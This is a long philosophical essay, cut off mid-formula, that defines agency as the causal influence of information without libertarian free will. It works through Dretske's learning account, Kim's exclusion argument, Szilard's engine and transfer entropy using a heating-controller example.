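# Defining Agency as the Causal Influence of Information, Without Libertarian Free Will

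## Agency, determinism and information: the terms of the question

Agency is the capacity of a system to act, rather than merely have things happen in it or to it. Philosophers have mostly studied agency in humans, and some hold that it requires free will. Other philosophers, and some physicists and computer scientists, define agency as a physical property. Under their definition, a system is an agent to the extent that the information it carries causally affects what it does and, through that, the world. This definition does not require a power to choose that is independent of prior causes.

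A heating controller is about the simplest machine the definition might apply to. Its sensor reads either "cold" or "warm", and the controller switches a heater on at "cold" and off at "warm". Ana, a person, comes home to a cold room and lights a fire. In both cases a low temperature produces a state inside the system, that state produces a movement (a relay closes, a hand strikes a match), and the room warms up. Most people would say that Ana did something. Fewer would say so of the controller, and the reason is not obvious. The comparison raises three topics that people often confuse. Ana has beliefs and desires, which bear on whether she is an agent. She could, it seems, have put on a coat instead, which bears on whether she has free will. If the house burns down, her neighbours may blame her, which is a matter of moral responsibility.

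### Agency, free will and moral responsibility

In the broadest sense, anything with effects is an agent. Acid acts on metal, the moon acts on the tides, and agency in this sense is "virtually everywhere", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, the performance of intentional actions. On the view that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard in the 1950s and 1960s, intentional action is the basic notion and other action derives from it. Suppose Ana intentionally lights a fire and unintentionally sets off the smoke alarm. Setting off the alarm is still her action, because the same event was intentional under another description, "lighting the fire".

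Davidson then supplied what philosophers now call the standard theory of action, according to which a movement is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Many later versions add intentions as a separate state. The beliefs and desires must make sense of the movement from the agent's point of view, as Ana's wish to be warm and her belief that a fire will warm her make sense of striking the match. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases in which a desire causes the movement by accident, but philosophers have found it hard to define precisely.

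Davidson appeals to causation because people often have several reasons for what they do and act on only one of them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*. Ana may want both to be warm and to impress a guest, and either desire would justify lighting the fire. If she acted only on her desire to be warm, Davidson thought, the difference can only be that this desire caused the movement and the other did not.

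The standard theory shares much with the informational definition. It defines agency by the causal effects of inner states that are about something, whether or not those states have causes of their own. But it doesn't settle whether a controller is an agent, because philosophers disagree about what has beliefs. Davidson thought that beliefs require language. Daniel Dennett ascribes beliefs to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behavior, and by that standard a controller might count as believing that the room is cold. Most defenders of the standard theory are stricter than Dennett and require that the right internal states, with the right content, actually exist. A minority of philosophers rejects the whole approach and holds that agents have a basic power to start actions, possibly for no reason, which no account of causation by inner states can capture.

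Philosophers have traditionally understood free will as a kind of control over one's choices and actions that makes them "up to" the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common readings of that phrase, that the agent could have done otherwise (the alternatives condition) and that the action originates in the agent (the source condition). Many philosophers accept both. The sense of moral responsibility that usually matters here is accountability. An accountable person who does wrong deserves blame simply for having done it, whether or not blaming her would deter anyone.

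Causation, agency, free will and moral responsibility do not always occur together. If the controller fails and the pipes burst, the controller caused the damage, just as a falling branch causes a broken car window in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will*, but it would be out of place to resent either one. Animals seem to choose what to do, yet most people reserve free will for persons. According to the same encyclopedia, John Martin Fischer accepts moral responsibility but denies free will. So a controller may be an agent even though nobody can blame it, and a successful definition of agency would not show that anyone has free will. Alfred Mele has defended the standard theory along similar lines, arguing that it is meant to explain what it is to perform an intentional action and that critics who fault it for leaving out autonomous or free agency have mistaken its scope.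 But some philosophers count free will among the requirements for agency itself, so a definition that leaves it out needs an argument against their view.

### What determinism is

Let *P* be a complete description of the universe at some moment in the past, say 100 million years ago, and let *L* be all the laws of nature. Determinism is the thesis that *P* and *L* together entail a single future.

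Determinism is often confused with fatalism and with predictability. Fatalism is the idea that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism doesn't imply this, because people's actions are among the causes of later events. Without the match, for example, Ana's room stays cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats determinism and predictability as logically unconnected where human beings and other finite predictors are concerned. A deterministic world can contain chaotic processes that no one living in it can predict, and much may still be easy to predict in a world with some chance.

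*P* has to cover the whole world because something from outside any smaller region could always interfere. Describing causes on this scale can make determinism look more threatening. In the encyclopedia's example, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer. If the listed causes are that the game is on, that he is thirsty and that he enjoyed a beer on other Saturdays, they look like perfectly good reasons. If the list instead contains the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature, Ted starts to look like a puppet. Yet if determinism is true, both lists are correct, and the state of the world in 1900 leads to Ted getting the beer through the causes on the first list.

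Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this. Their best-known argument, the consequence argument, starts from the premise that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, and infers that nobody controls what follows from them. Libertarians (the term here is unrelated to politics) are incompatibilists who believe that people do choose freely and conclude that determinism is false. Similarly, a compatibilist about agency holds that agency can exist even if determinism is true, and anyone who defines agency by the causal influence of information is committed to at least that view.

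Quantum mechanics does not settle the dispute, because its laws are deterministic on some interpretations and indeterministic on others. Even if they are indeterministic, chance at the scale of particles may make no difference to objects as large as hands and brains. This possibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "near determinism", raises the same worry about human action as strict determinism. A definition of agency should therefore not depend on whether the laws of physics are deterministic.

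### One bit of information

To speak of information exactly, one needs a measure of it, and the usual one comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication of 1948. Shannon began with uncertainty. The entropy of a variable *X* is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values that *X* can take and p(x) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. Let *X* be the controller's reading, and let "cold" and "warm" be equally likely. Then H(X) = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

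Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. Let *Y* be the state of the heater, and suppose the heater is on whenever the reading is "cold" and off whenever it is "warm". The uncertainty about the heater is 1 bit before anyone looks at the sensor and 0 afterwards, so the reading and the heater share 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information.

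Mutual information drops quickly as the heater becomes unreliable. If the heater responds wrongly to one in ten readings of each kind, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, and mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits. If the heater runs at random, mutual information is 0. It also depends on the climate. With a faultless controller in a mild climate, where one reading in eight is "cold", mutual information is only about 0.54 bits. In a cold store where the reading never changes, it is 0, even though the wiring is the same. Mutual information describes how two things vary together over some range of occasions, so anyone who uses it to define agency has to decide which range.

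### Correlation and influence

Mutual information is also symmetric. The reading and the heater each carry 1 bit about the other, so we can't tell from their mutual information which one drives the other, or whether either does. Suppose the controller also has a lamp that the sensor lights whenever the reading is "cold". The lamp and the heater then share 1 bit, and an observer could predict the heater from the lamp without error, even though the lamp has no effect on the heater.

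An intervention brings this out. To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes, and then see what else changes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(*X* = *x*) for setting *X* to the value *x*. Disconnect the lamp from the sensor and light it with a battery, and the heater carries on as before:

- P(heater on | lamp lit) = 1, but P(heater on | do(lamp lit)) = ½.
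- P(heater on | do(reading = cold)) = 1, and P(heater on | do(reading = warm)) = 0.

The first line describes correlation without influence, and the second describes influence. Forcing the heater on does not change the present reading, but it changes a later one because the room warms up. The controller and the room form a loop, so any claim about what influences what must include the times involved.

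Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process of a suitably external kind, with no essential connection to human beings. A branch that falls on the sensor and jams it at "cold" would count. Some philosophers have based the theory of causation on free action, which had a central role in Peter Menzies and Huw Price's 1993 theory. *Causation and Manipulability* gives reasons for thinking this basis inadequate and uses interventions instead. If interventions had to be free acts, defining agency in terms of them would be circular.

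### The definition and four tests for it

The definition is a schema: *a system is an agent to the degree that intervening on the information it carries would change what it does and what follows.* More exactly, some state inside the system has mutual information with something else, usually in the surroundings. Setting that state to different values changes the system's output and, through it, what happens afterwards.

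The last requirement can fail even when each step in a causal chain makes a difference to the next. Suppose a controller runs one of two identical heaters, the left one when the reading is "cold" and the right one when it is "warm". The reading affects the controller's output, and the output affects the room, which would be colder with neither heater running. But the reading doesn't affect the room's temperature, because either heater warms it equally. To test the requirement, one therefore has to change the first step in the chain and check whether the final outcome changes.

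The ordinary controller meets every condition of the schema. The schema's defenders can accept that the controller is an agent to a very low degree, or they can add conditions that exclude it. Either way, the resulting definition has to fit the clear cases, rule something out, use only physical terms, and not require undetermined choice.

Clear cases are those on which nearly everyone agrees before doing any theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) contrasts picking up a cup of coffee, which a person does, with the beating of her heart, which happens in her. Bacteria and robots are not clear cases. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, for instance, count bacteria as minimal agents but not the artificial systems they considered, and a definition should not be judged by whether it agrees with them. Even the heartbeat is a problem for the bare schema. Pressure sensors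 in the arteries send signals to the brainstem, which slows or speeds the heart, and interfering with those signals changes the pulse, so under the schema a heartbeat looks much more like picking up the coffee than it should.

A definition of agency is also useless if everything satisfies it, and a definition based on information runs this risk because information is so common. A stone's temperature, for example, has mutual information with the sunshine. It also has causal influence, since a stone heated by other means would still melt the frost around it. If melting frost counts as something the stone does, then the stone is an agent, and the definition again covers agents in the sense that acid is an agent. To exclude the stone, the definition needs a stricter sense of either "carries information" or "does".

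The definition must be in physical terms, so it can use words like "goal", "belief" and "self" only if they have already been explained in terms of states, probabilities and interventions. The standard theory of action, as it stands, does not meet this requirement. It takes beliefs and desires for granted, and what it is to have states with such content is among the most disputed questions in the philosophy of mind. A purely informational definition avoids the dispute but gives up the easiest way of telling Ana from the controller.

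Undetermined choice is most likely to enter a definition of agency unnoticed through ordinary words such as "option" and "could". *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a site for research on AI safety), makes the freedom to choose between options the first requirement for an agent, and adds that the choice need not be free from causal influence. These claims are consistent if "could" has a meaning compatible with determinism. Interventions offer one. The heater could have been off in the sense that it would have been off had something set the reading to "warm". We can test a definition by supposing that determinism is true and seeing whether any part of it has to change. In the controller's case, nothing does. The probabilities of ½ are the frequencies of each reading over a season, and they would be the same if the weather fixed every reading in advance. A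 libertarian will answer that this sense of "could" is too easy to satisfy, because it applies to the heater as well as to Ana and leaves open whether she could have kept the match in its box with everything up to that moment exactly the same.

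## Whether information can cause behaviour

The definition assumes that information can make a difference to what a system does. Inside the controller, though, a voltage closes the relay. The voltage carries the information that the room is cold, but it would apparently close the relay just as well if it carried no information. The philosopher Fred Dretske compared this problem to a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her notes have a meaning, but it has nothing to do with why the glass breaks. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, discusses another of Dretske's comparisons, a brick from Hoboken whose place of manufacture does not help it break a window.

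Philosophers once asked how an immaterial mind could move a body. Most now ask how mental properties could be relevant to what bodies do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*. Information doesn't require a mind, so we can also ask how the information in a controller could be relevant to what the controller does.

### Dretske's answer: learning

Dretske gives his main account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he takes behaviour to be a process in which an internal state *C* causes a movement *M*. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has done nothing, because the movement was not caused by something inside the rat.

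Dretske's basic notion of information is indication, or lawful correlation. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. In a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain that year, so one state can indicate many things. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, reports that *C* indicates a condition only if the probability of that condition given *C* is 1, with background conditions held fixed. This is much stricter than mutual information. A sensor that errs one time in ten still shares about half a bit of information with the room's temperature, yet its reading "cold" does not strictly indicate anything about that temperature. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe indication more loosely as strong correlation, which is easier to find in a nervous system.

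Dretske then separates two kinds of cause. Suppose a friend's garage door opens by itself whenever the day gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the motor starts. This is the triggering cause, and an engineer could describe it in detail without explaining why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to connect them, perhaps that the open door cools the house or lets the dog out. It is the cause of *C*'s being set up to produce *M* rather than something else. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

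Dretske's proposal is that information can be a structuring cause even when it isn't a triggering one. Take a rat in a box with a light and a lever, where pressing the lever produces food only while the light is on:

1. From the start, some state *C* in the rat's brain occurs when the light is on. *C* has no effect on the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives.
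3. After enough repetitions, *C* comes to cause pressing.

The connection forms because *C* correlates with the light, and the light with the food. Had *C* occurred at random, pressing during *C* would have produced food no more often than pressing at other times, and learning would not have given *C* control of the paw. So the correlation between *C* and the light helps explain why *C* now moves the paw, although the neurons alone cause each movement. Dretske adds that *C* acquires the function of indicating the light, and can then misrepresent the light as on when it is off. He regards a state with this function as a simple belief. On his account, the rat's desire is its tendency to form connections that lead to food.

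*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects to treating people and thermostats alike. Dretske had compared a thermostat that turns on the furnace because the temperature drops with a duke who stands up because the queen enters. The essay points out that the Dutch conjunction "doordat" fits only the thermostat and "aangezien" fits only the duke, which suggests that a reason is not a kind of cause. But it also notes that a third Dutch conjunction, "omdat", fits both. And even if a language has separate words for reasons and causes, that might be because reasons are a special kind of cause.

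### Machines, plants and animals

In "Machines, Plants and Animals: The Origins of Agency" (1999), Dretske applies the account to agency. An agent's thoughts must control its behaviour, and must do so because of their content. As he puts it, "The thinking must explain the doing" (quoted in Bauer, *Normativity without Artifice*, 2007). Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) restates the account as three conditions: an internal state correlates with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation.

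A thermostat meets only the first condition. Its metal strip controls the furnace because the strip indicates the temperature, but the purpose belongs to the engineer who noticed this and connected the two. No engineer designed the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dretske denies that it changes colour in order to attract pollinators, as botanists say, because it would do so whether or not any pollinators came. Natural selection may explain why plants built this way are the ones that survive, but no individual plant came to be built this way because of what its own states indicated. A rat that learns to press a lever does meet the conditions, and so does Ana, who has learned that fires warm rooms.

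Requiring learning helps distinguish a heartbeat from picking up a cup of coffee, which the bare schema could not easily do. The reflex that slows or speeds the heart is not learned, so on Dretske's account an ordinary change of pulse is not an action. But the learning requirement alone is too permissive. Lockery and Stich argue that Pavlovian conditioning fits Dretske's pattern about as well as the rat's conditioning does. If they are right, a dog that salivates at a bell meets Dretske's conditions, although salivating is something that happens to the dog.

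Butlin finds a similar problem in AlexNet, a neural network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. During training, patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas come to produce the output "panda", and they do so because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, though it does not seem to pursue any goal. Butlin proposes a further requirement, that the system learn to produce outputs because of what they lead to. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, satisfies it. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after action *a* in state *s*, and after each step moves the estimate in the direction of

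R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where *R* is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose an action earns nothing at once but leads to a state worth 10, with γ = 0.9 and a current estimate of 0. The expression equals 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate rises, and the program becomes more likely to take the action because of where it leads. AlexNet's outputs never affect which image comes next. The added requirement also seems to exclude the salivating dog, because in Pavlov's experiments the food arrives whatever the dog does.

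Dretske wrote in 1993 that artificial systems could not be genuinely intelligent, since intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial system comes from a designer. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions artificial networks that learn.

Critics have also questioned whether the learning requirement is too strict. Daniel Dennett asked why evolution or design could not play the same role as learning. Butlin accepts the requirement for the sake of argument, but thinks it is a weak defence to say only that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. Bauer adds that Dretske accepts natural purposes when he explains how states come to represent things. If evolution can give a state the function of indicating summer, Dretske needs a further reason to deny that the flower changes colour for a purpose.

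### What learning leaves unexplained

Ludwig asks us to imagine a person who came into existence five minutes ago. We would explain what he does by his reasons, even though he has no history of learning. This is a strong objection to Dretske, but not to the schema, which depends only on what would happen if something changed the person's present states.

Human beliefs also do not produce fixed movements. If Ana believes that a guest has insulted her, she may return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else she believes and wants. Dretske's account explains why a state came to cause one type of movement, so the history of learning seems irrelevant when the state later causes a different one. Lockery and Stich likewise conclude that the account describes animal learning well but human belief badly.

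Ludwig's deepest objection is that *C*'s function arises too late to explain how *C* came to control the paw. On Dretske's account, *C* has the function of indicating the light only once it controls the paw, and it came to do so because it was correlated with the light during training. Ludwig concludes that the content of beliefs, as Dretske describes them, is not what makes them cause behaviour. But his argument leaves the earlier correlation, which is information in the plain sense, with a causal role in bringing the paw under *C*'s control.

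The content of the rat's internal state has no obvious role each time the rat presses the lever. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics complained that Dretske had explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how the state's content matters to each single movement. The paper tries to extend his account to single movements. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is a general reason to think that no such extension can succeed.

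### The exclusion argument

Kim developed his argument against philosophers who hold that mental properties are not physical properties but still cause physical events. Applied to the controller, it starts from five claims:

1. *Efficacy.* The information that the room is cold causes the relay to close.
2. *Distinctness.* This information is not the same thing as the voltage that carries it.
3. *Closure.* If a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. Here that is the voltage, given the rest of the circuit.
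4. *Exclusion.* No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is overdetermined, as a death is when two bullets hit the heart together.
5. *No regular overdetermination.* Relays do not close twice over in this way whenever a message controls them.

If the voltage suffices and nothing else can also suffice, the information causes nothing. The claims cannot all be true, and the usual choice is to give up either efficacy or distinctness. *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains that Kim gave up distinctness in the case of the mind because he was sure that mental causes exist. One could likewise say that the information is the voltage, but another sensor might send the same message by radio, and the message would then have to be identical with two different things.

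Someone who wants a purely physical definition of agency can hardly reject causal closure. *Explaining Causal Closure* gives a weaker version, on which a physical event with a cause at some time has a physical cause at that time, but the exclusion argument needs that physical cause to be sufficient. Exclusion is easier to question. According to *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2*, Kim's own statements of it concern causes that are complete and independent. Two bullets that hit the same victim are independent, since either could have missed. A message and the voltage that carries it are not, because that voltage in that circuit always carries that message. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes the same kind of dependence in the mind, where a person's wish to eat a peach depends on a physical state that is sufficient for her eating it. Kim would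 answer that dependence makes the problem worse, because if the message inherits all its causal power from the voltage, it is hard to see what the message adds.

### One message, many voltages

Suppose the sensor sends the controller a voltage between 0 and 5 volts, and the relay closes above 2.5. Any voltage above that threshold carries the message "cold", and the rest carry "warm". At 4.2 volts, the heater comes on. Changing the voltage to 4.1 or 3 changes the carrier but not the message, and the heater still comes on. Changing it to 0.8 changes the message to "warm", and the heater stays off.

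Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, no more and no less specific than the effect requires. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at any other shade of red, so the triangle's redness is the better candidate for the cause. By the same reasoning, the voltage of 4.2 is more specific than the heater's response requires, and the message "cold" is just specific enough.

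In 2009, Christian List and Peter Menzies turned a similar idea into a test. One thing makes a difference to another if the second would occur given the first and would not occur without it. If the voltage had not been exactly 4.2, it would most likely have been something close, such as 4.19, and the heater would still have come on. So the message made a difference to the heater, but the exact voltage did not. This reverses the usual exclusion, because the message excludes its carrier as a cause. But the result depends on the circuit. If the sensor could produce only 4.2 or 0.8 volts, then without 4.2 there would have been 0.8 and the heater would have stayed off, so the voltage and the message would both have made a difference. List and Menzies accept this, and hold that whether a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one depends on the facts about each system, and that Kim's principle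 is not true in general.

James Woodward, who has the most developed interventionist theory of causation, asks whether setting the message has a definite effect. It does, because every way of setting it to "cold" turns the heater on. If 3 volts turned on a fan instead, the effect of setting the message to "cold" would depend on which voltage was used. Michael Baumgartner has objected that an intervention on the message is supposed to leave the heater's other causes alone, and nobody can change the message from "cold" to "warm" without changing the voltage, which is one of those causes. Woodward replied by amending his definition so that an intervention on a variable need not hold fixed whatever that variable consists of. Critics call the amendment convenient. But the original requirement would call here for an experiment that is impossible in principle, and it seems odd to make causal claims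 depend on such an experiment. *Exclusion Excluded* describes a lively debate over whether Woodward's theory allows its defenders to reject exclusion at all.

Kim, by contrast, thought of causes as producing their effects, and only the voltage drives current through the relay's coil. He would say that making a difference to an effect is not the same as producing it. He is right that one can occur without the other, but the schema for agency depends only on what would change under an intervention, and the message meets that criterion. Numerical measures of influence, which express in bits how far one variable drives another, use the same criterion.

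The three replies show that a coarse-grained state of the carrier can be a cause, but not that the state's correlation with the temperature makes any difference. That correlation is the counterpart of the meaning of the soprano's song. In the voltage example, "cold" is so far just a name for a range of voltages. If the sensor breaks and sends 4.2 volts whatever the temperature, the message is still "cold" and the heater still comes on, though the voltage no longer carries any information about the room.

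### What one bit is worth

Physics has a case in which such a correlation does make a measurable difference. James Clerk Maxwell imagined in the nineteenth century a tiny being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones by opening and closing a door. One side of the box heats up and the other cools, apparently without any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Leo Szilard simplified the idea in 1929 to an engine with one molecule:

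1. A box at temperature *T* holds a single molecule. A partition drops into the middle, trapping the molecule on the left or the right with equal probability.
2. A device measures which side the molecule is on and records the result, which is one bit.
3. The device attaches a weight so that the partition can move only away from the molecule.
4. The molecule pushes the partition to the far wall, lifting the weight, while heat from the surroundings keeps its temperature constant.

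The pressure of one molecule in a volume *V* is kT/V, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. As the volume doubles, the work comes to

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2.

At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lifting an apple by a metre would take about 350 billion billion cycles. Without the measurement, no such cycle could extract work on average from surroundings at a single temperature. The device still obeys the second law because it must eventually clear its memory. As Rolf Landauer argued in 1961, erasing a random bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which cancels the gain.

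Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda later extended the limit to imperfect measurements. The average extra work is at most *kT* ln 2 times the mutual information, in bits, between the record and the molecule. If the measurement is wrong one time in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the limit is about 0.37*kT*. The engine can reach this limit by stopping the partition when the side recorded as occupied fills nine tenths of the box. When the record is right, the engine gains *kT* ln 1.8, or 0.59*kT*. When it is wrong, the partition squeezes the molecule into a tenth of the box, which takes 1.61*kT* of work. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.59*kT* − 0.1 × 1.61*kT*, or 0.37*kT*.

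If each record is replaced with the result of a coin toss and the rest of the machine is left alone, the memory still holds "left" or "right" equally often, in the same physical form, and still moves the partition in the same way. But the average work per cycle falls from a gain of 0.37*kT* to a loss of 0.51*kT*, because the records no longer correlate with the molecule's position. Nothing else has changed. The soprano's glass would break whatever her notes meant, whereas the weight in Szilard's engine rises over many cycles only if the records correlate with the molecule's position. The limit on the work is also the same whether the record is a voltage or a magnet. In 2010 Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues showed the effect in an experiment, using measurement and feedback to make a microscopic bead climb, step by step, against a force. The same kind of scrambling can help identify which information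 an organism needs to survive.

This answers the difficulty about the broken sensor. A sensor stuck at 4.2 volts still turns the heater on during a cold night, but over a winter it makes the room too hot on mild days. The correlation between the sensor's signal and the temperature therefore affects how well the heater's activity fits the weather, even though it doesn't change what the "cold" signal does on a cold night. The schema covers this effect because it includes the consequences of an output as well as the output itself.

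Kim could fairly reply that in each cycle of the engine, the position of the molecule, the state of the memory and the mechanism determine everything that happens. All the energy comes from the surrounding heat, and none from the information. A correlation is a property of many cycles, or of a probability distribution over them, so it isn't an additional physical cause within any single cycle. Szilard's engine therefore doesn't refute the exclusion argument for single events.

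The amount of information also does not determine what a system does with it. If someone swaps the labels, so that the memory records "left" when the molecule is probably on the right, the record and the molecule still share 0.53 bits, but the same mechanism now loses about 1.39*kT* per cycle. A correlation needs a mechanism that fits it to be useful. A designer supplies that fit in the engine, and learning supplies it in Dretske's rat. *Causation and the Objectification of Agency* (Schulz, 2015) uses a version of Maxwell's demon as the model of an agent. But the work limit holds for any device with the right feedback, so we cannot use it to determine whether the device acts.

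### Russell's objection

Defining agency as the causal influence of information assumes that there are causes. Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that advanced physics does not use the notion of cause. Its equations relate the state of a system at one time to its state at another, and in the standard classical cases either state determines the other. Nothing in the equations marks one state as the cause and the other as the effect. If Russell is right, this definition of agency relies on a notion that physicists have discarded.

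The objection is at least as damaging to Kim's argument. A voltage is sufficient to close a relay only if nothing interferes, and a condition that rules out all interference has to include the state of a very large part of the world. If fundamental physics contains only such states and the equations relating them, it doesn't contain the small, local, sufficient causes that were supposed to make messages causally redundant.

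Nancy Cartwright replied to Russell in 1979 that we need causes to tell effective strategies from useless ones. Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, gives the example of smoker's breath. Smoking and bad breath both correlate with cancer, but a list of correlations doesn't tell us that quitting lowers the risk and mints do not. The argument shows that we can't do without causal claims, but not yet that anything in nature corresponds to them.

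Ismael looks to thermodynamics for what gives influence its direction in time. Coffee and cream mix and do not separate again, although the laws governing their molecules are the same in both directions. On the account she uses, this is because the universe began in a highly ordered state. That beginning also explains why there are records, such as a half-mixed cup, which is evidence that cream was added earlier. Suppose that something switches Ana's heater on, while the ordered beginning and the present large-scale state of the world are held fixed. The probabilities for this evening change, but the probability that this morning was cold does not, because the frost on the window and the rest of the present state already settle it. Influence therefore runs forwards in time.

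This holds only for variables that describe things on a large scale, such as temperatures and footprints, and not for the exact state of every particle. Judea Pearl thought the direction of causation comes from how investigators divide up the world when they decide which variables to treat as set from outside. Ismael considers that incomplete. She argues that the large-scale pattern existed before any investigators, and that agents came into existence by exploiting it. If she is right, causal influence is real but not fundamental, and so is agency defined by it. Agency would be a physical property like temperature, which a single molecule does not have.

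### Does causation presuppose agency?

On Menzies and Price's theory, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. Defining agency by causal influence would then be circular, and the word "free" would bring back the notion of libertarian free will that the definition was supposed to avoid.

Menzies and Price defended their theory by arguing that people learn what it is to bring something about from direct experience of doing it, before they have a general idea of causation, much as they learn what red is by seeing red things. That may explain how a child acquires the idea, but it doesn't help a definition that has to apply to bacteria and controllers in physical terms.

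Woodward defines an intervention without reference to an agent. On his account, a process *I* is an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y* if it causes *X* to take some value; overrides whatever else normally determines *X*; affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*; and is not correlated with any other cause of *Y* that works by a route outside *X*. A person's choice to open a window to cool the sensor may fail these conditions, since the draught might also blow out the heater's pilot light. A falling branch that jams the sensor can satisfy them if it disturbs nothing else. So an experimenter's free choice is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intervention.

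These conditions use the word "causes", and Woodward admits that they do not reduce causation to something else. To test whether the reading affects the heater, one must already know something about what the branch affects, but not whether the reading affects the heater or whether anything is an agent. A definition of agency based on interventions therefore leaves causation unexplained, as most definitions in biology do, but it isn't circular.

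Schulz argues for the opposite order of explanation, in which our concept of a cause comes from our concept of acting. When we say that a stone broke a window, he thinks, we describe the stone using part of a scheme that fits agents. He explains acting thermodynamically, as a feedback cycle in which a system uses energy and information to bring about processes that would not happen spontaneously. His claim is about the concept of causation and leaves open what causation is in nature, so people could have learned to think about causes by acting even if acting is itself one kind of causal process. But someone who took his claim to be about causation itself could not also define agency by causal influence, and would have to describe the feedback cycle without using the word "cause".

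## Measuring influence in both directions: empowerment and plasticity

A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. Suppose that the air pressure each day is either low or high, with equal probability and independently of the day before. The barometer shows the pressure exactly, and a storm follows the next day if and only if the pressure is low. Today's reading and tomorrow's weather then share 1 bit of mutual information, the maximum for two binary variables. But pushing the needle down brings no storm, because low pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Mutual information therefore can't serve as a measure of the barometer's influence on the weather, which should be 0 bits.

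### Using the order of events

The mutual information between one thing now and another thing later isn't enough to measure influence, even though causes come before their effects. Schreiber pointed out in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) that it doesn't separate information that two systems exchange from information they share because of a common history or common inputs. For example, two clocks on a wall each predict what the other will show in an hour, though neither affects the other.

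Schreiber's alternative, transfer entropy, first takes account of what the target's own past already predicts. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the simplest form, for the transfer from *Y* to *X*:

T(Y→X) = H(X(t+1) | X(t)) − H(X(t+1) | X(t), Y(t)).

Here X(t) is the value of *X* at time *t*. The first term is the uncertainty about the next value of *X* given its present value, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given *Y* as well. For the clocks the result is 0, as it should be, because a clock's present reading already determines its next one.

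For the barometer, the answer is still 1 bit. Today's weather doesn't help predict tomorrow's, but today's reading predicts it perfectly, so the whole bit counts as transfer. Conditioning on air pressure as well would reduce this to 0, but only someone who already knew that pressure was the common cause would think to do that.

Transfer entropy can also miss real influence. If a timer flips a switch every minute and a lamp copies the switch one minute later, the lamp alternates between on and off, so its present state perfectly predicts its next state. The switch's position adds no information, and the transfer entropy is 0. Yet the switch does influence the lamp, since holding the switch on would keep the lamp on.

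A lamp with a push button raises a subtler problem. Each press toggles the lamp, and someone presses at random. Whether the button is pressed doesn't by itself predict whether the lamp will be on, and neither does the lamp's present state, but the two together predict it exactly. Transfer entropy attributes the whole bit of information about the lamp's next state to the button. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that an influence which exists only in combination doesn't flow from either part, and concludes that transfer entropy doesn't measure information flow at all. For a theory of agency, I think this objection matters less than the barometer problem, because the button does make a difference to the lamp, even if "flow" is a poor word for it.

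Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, applies the same idea to whole sequences of signals. Suppose *X* and *Y* take turns for *n* steps, with *X* going first. The directed information from *X* to *Y* is

I(X→Y) = Σ I(X(1:i); Y(i) | Y(1:i−1)),

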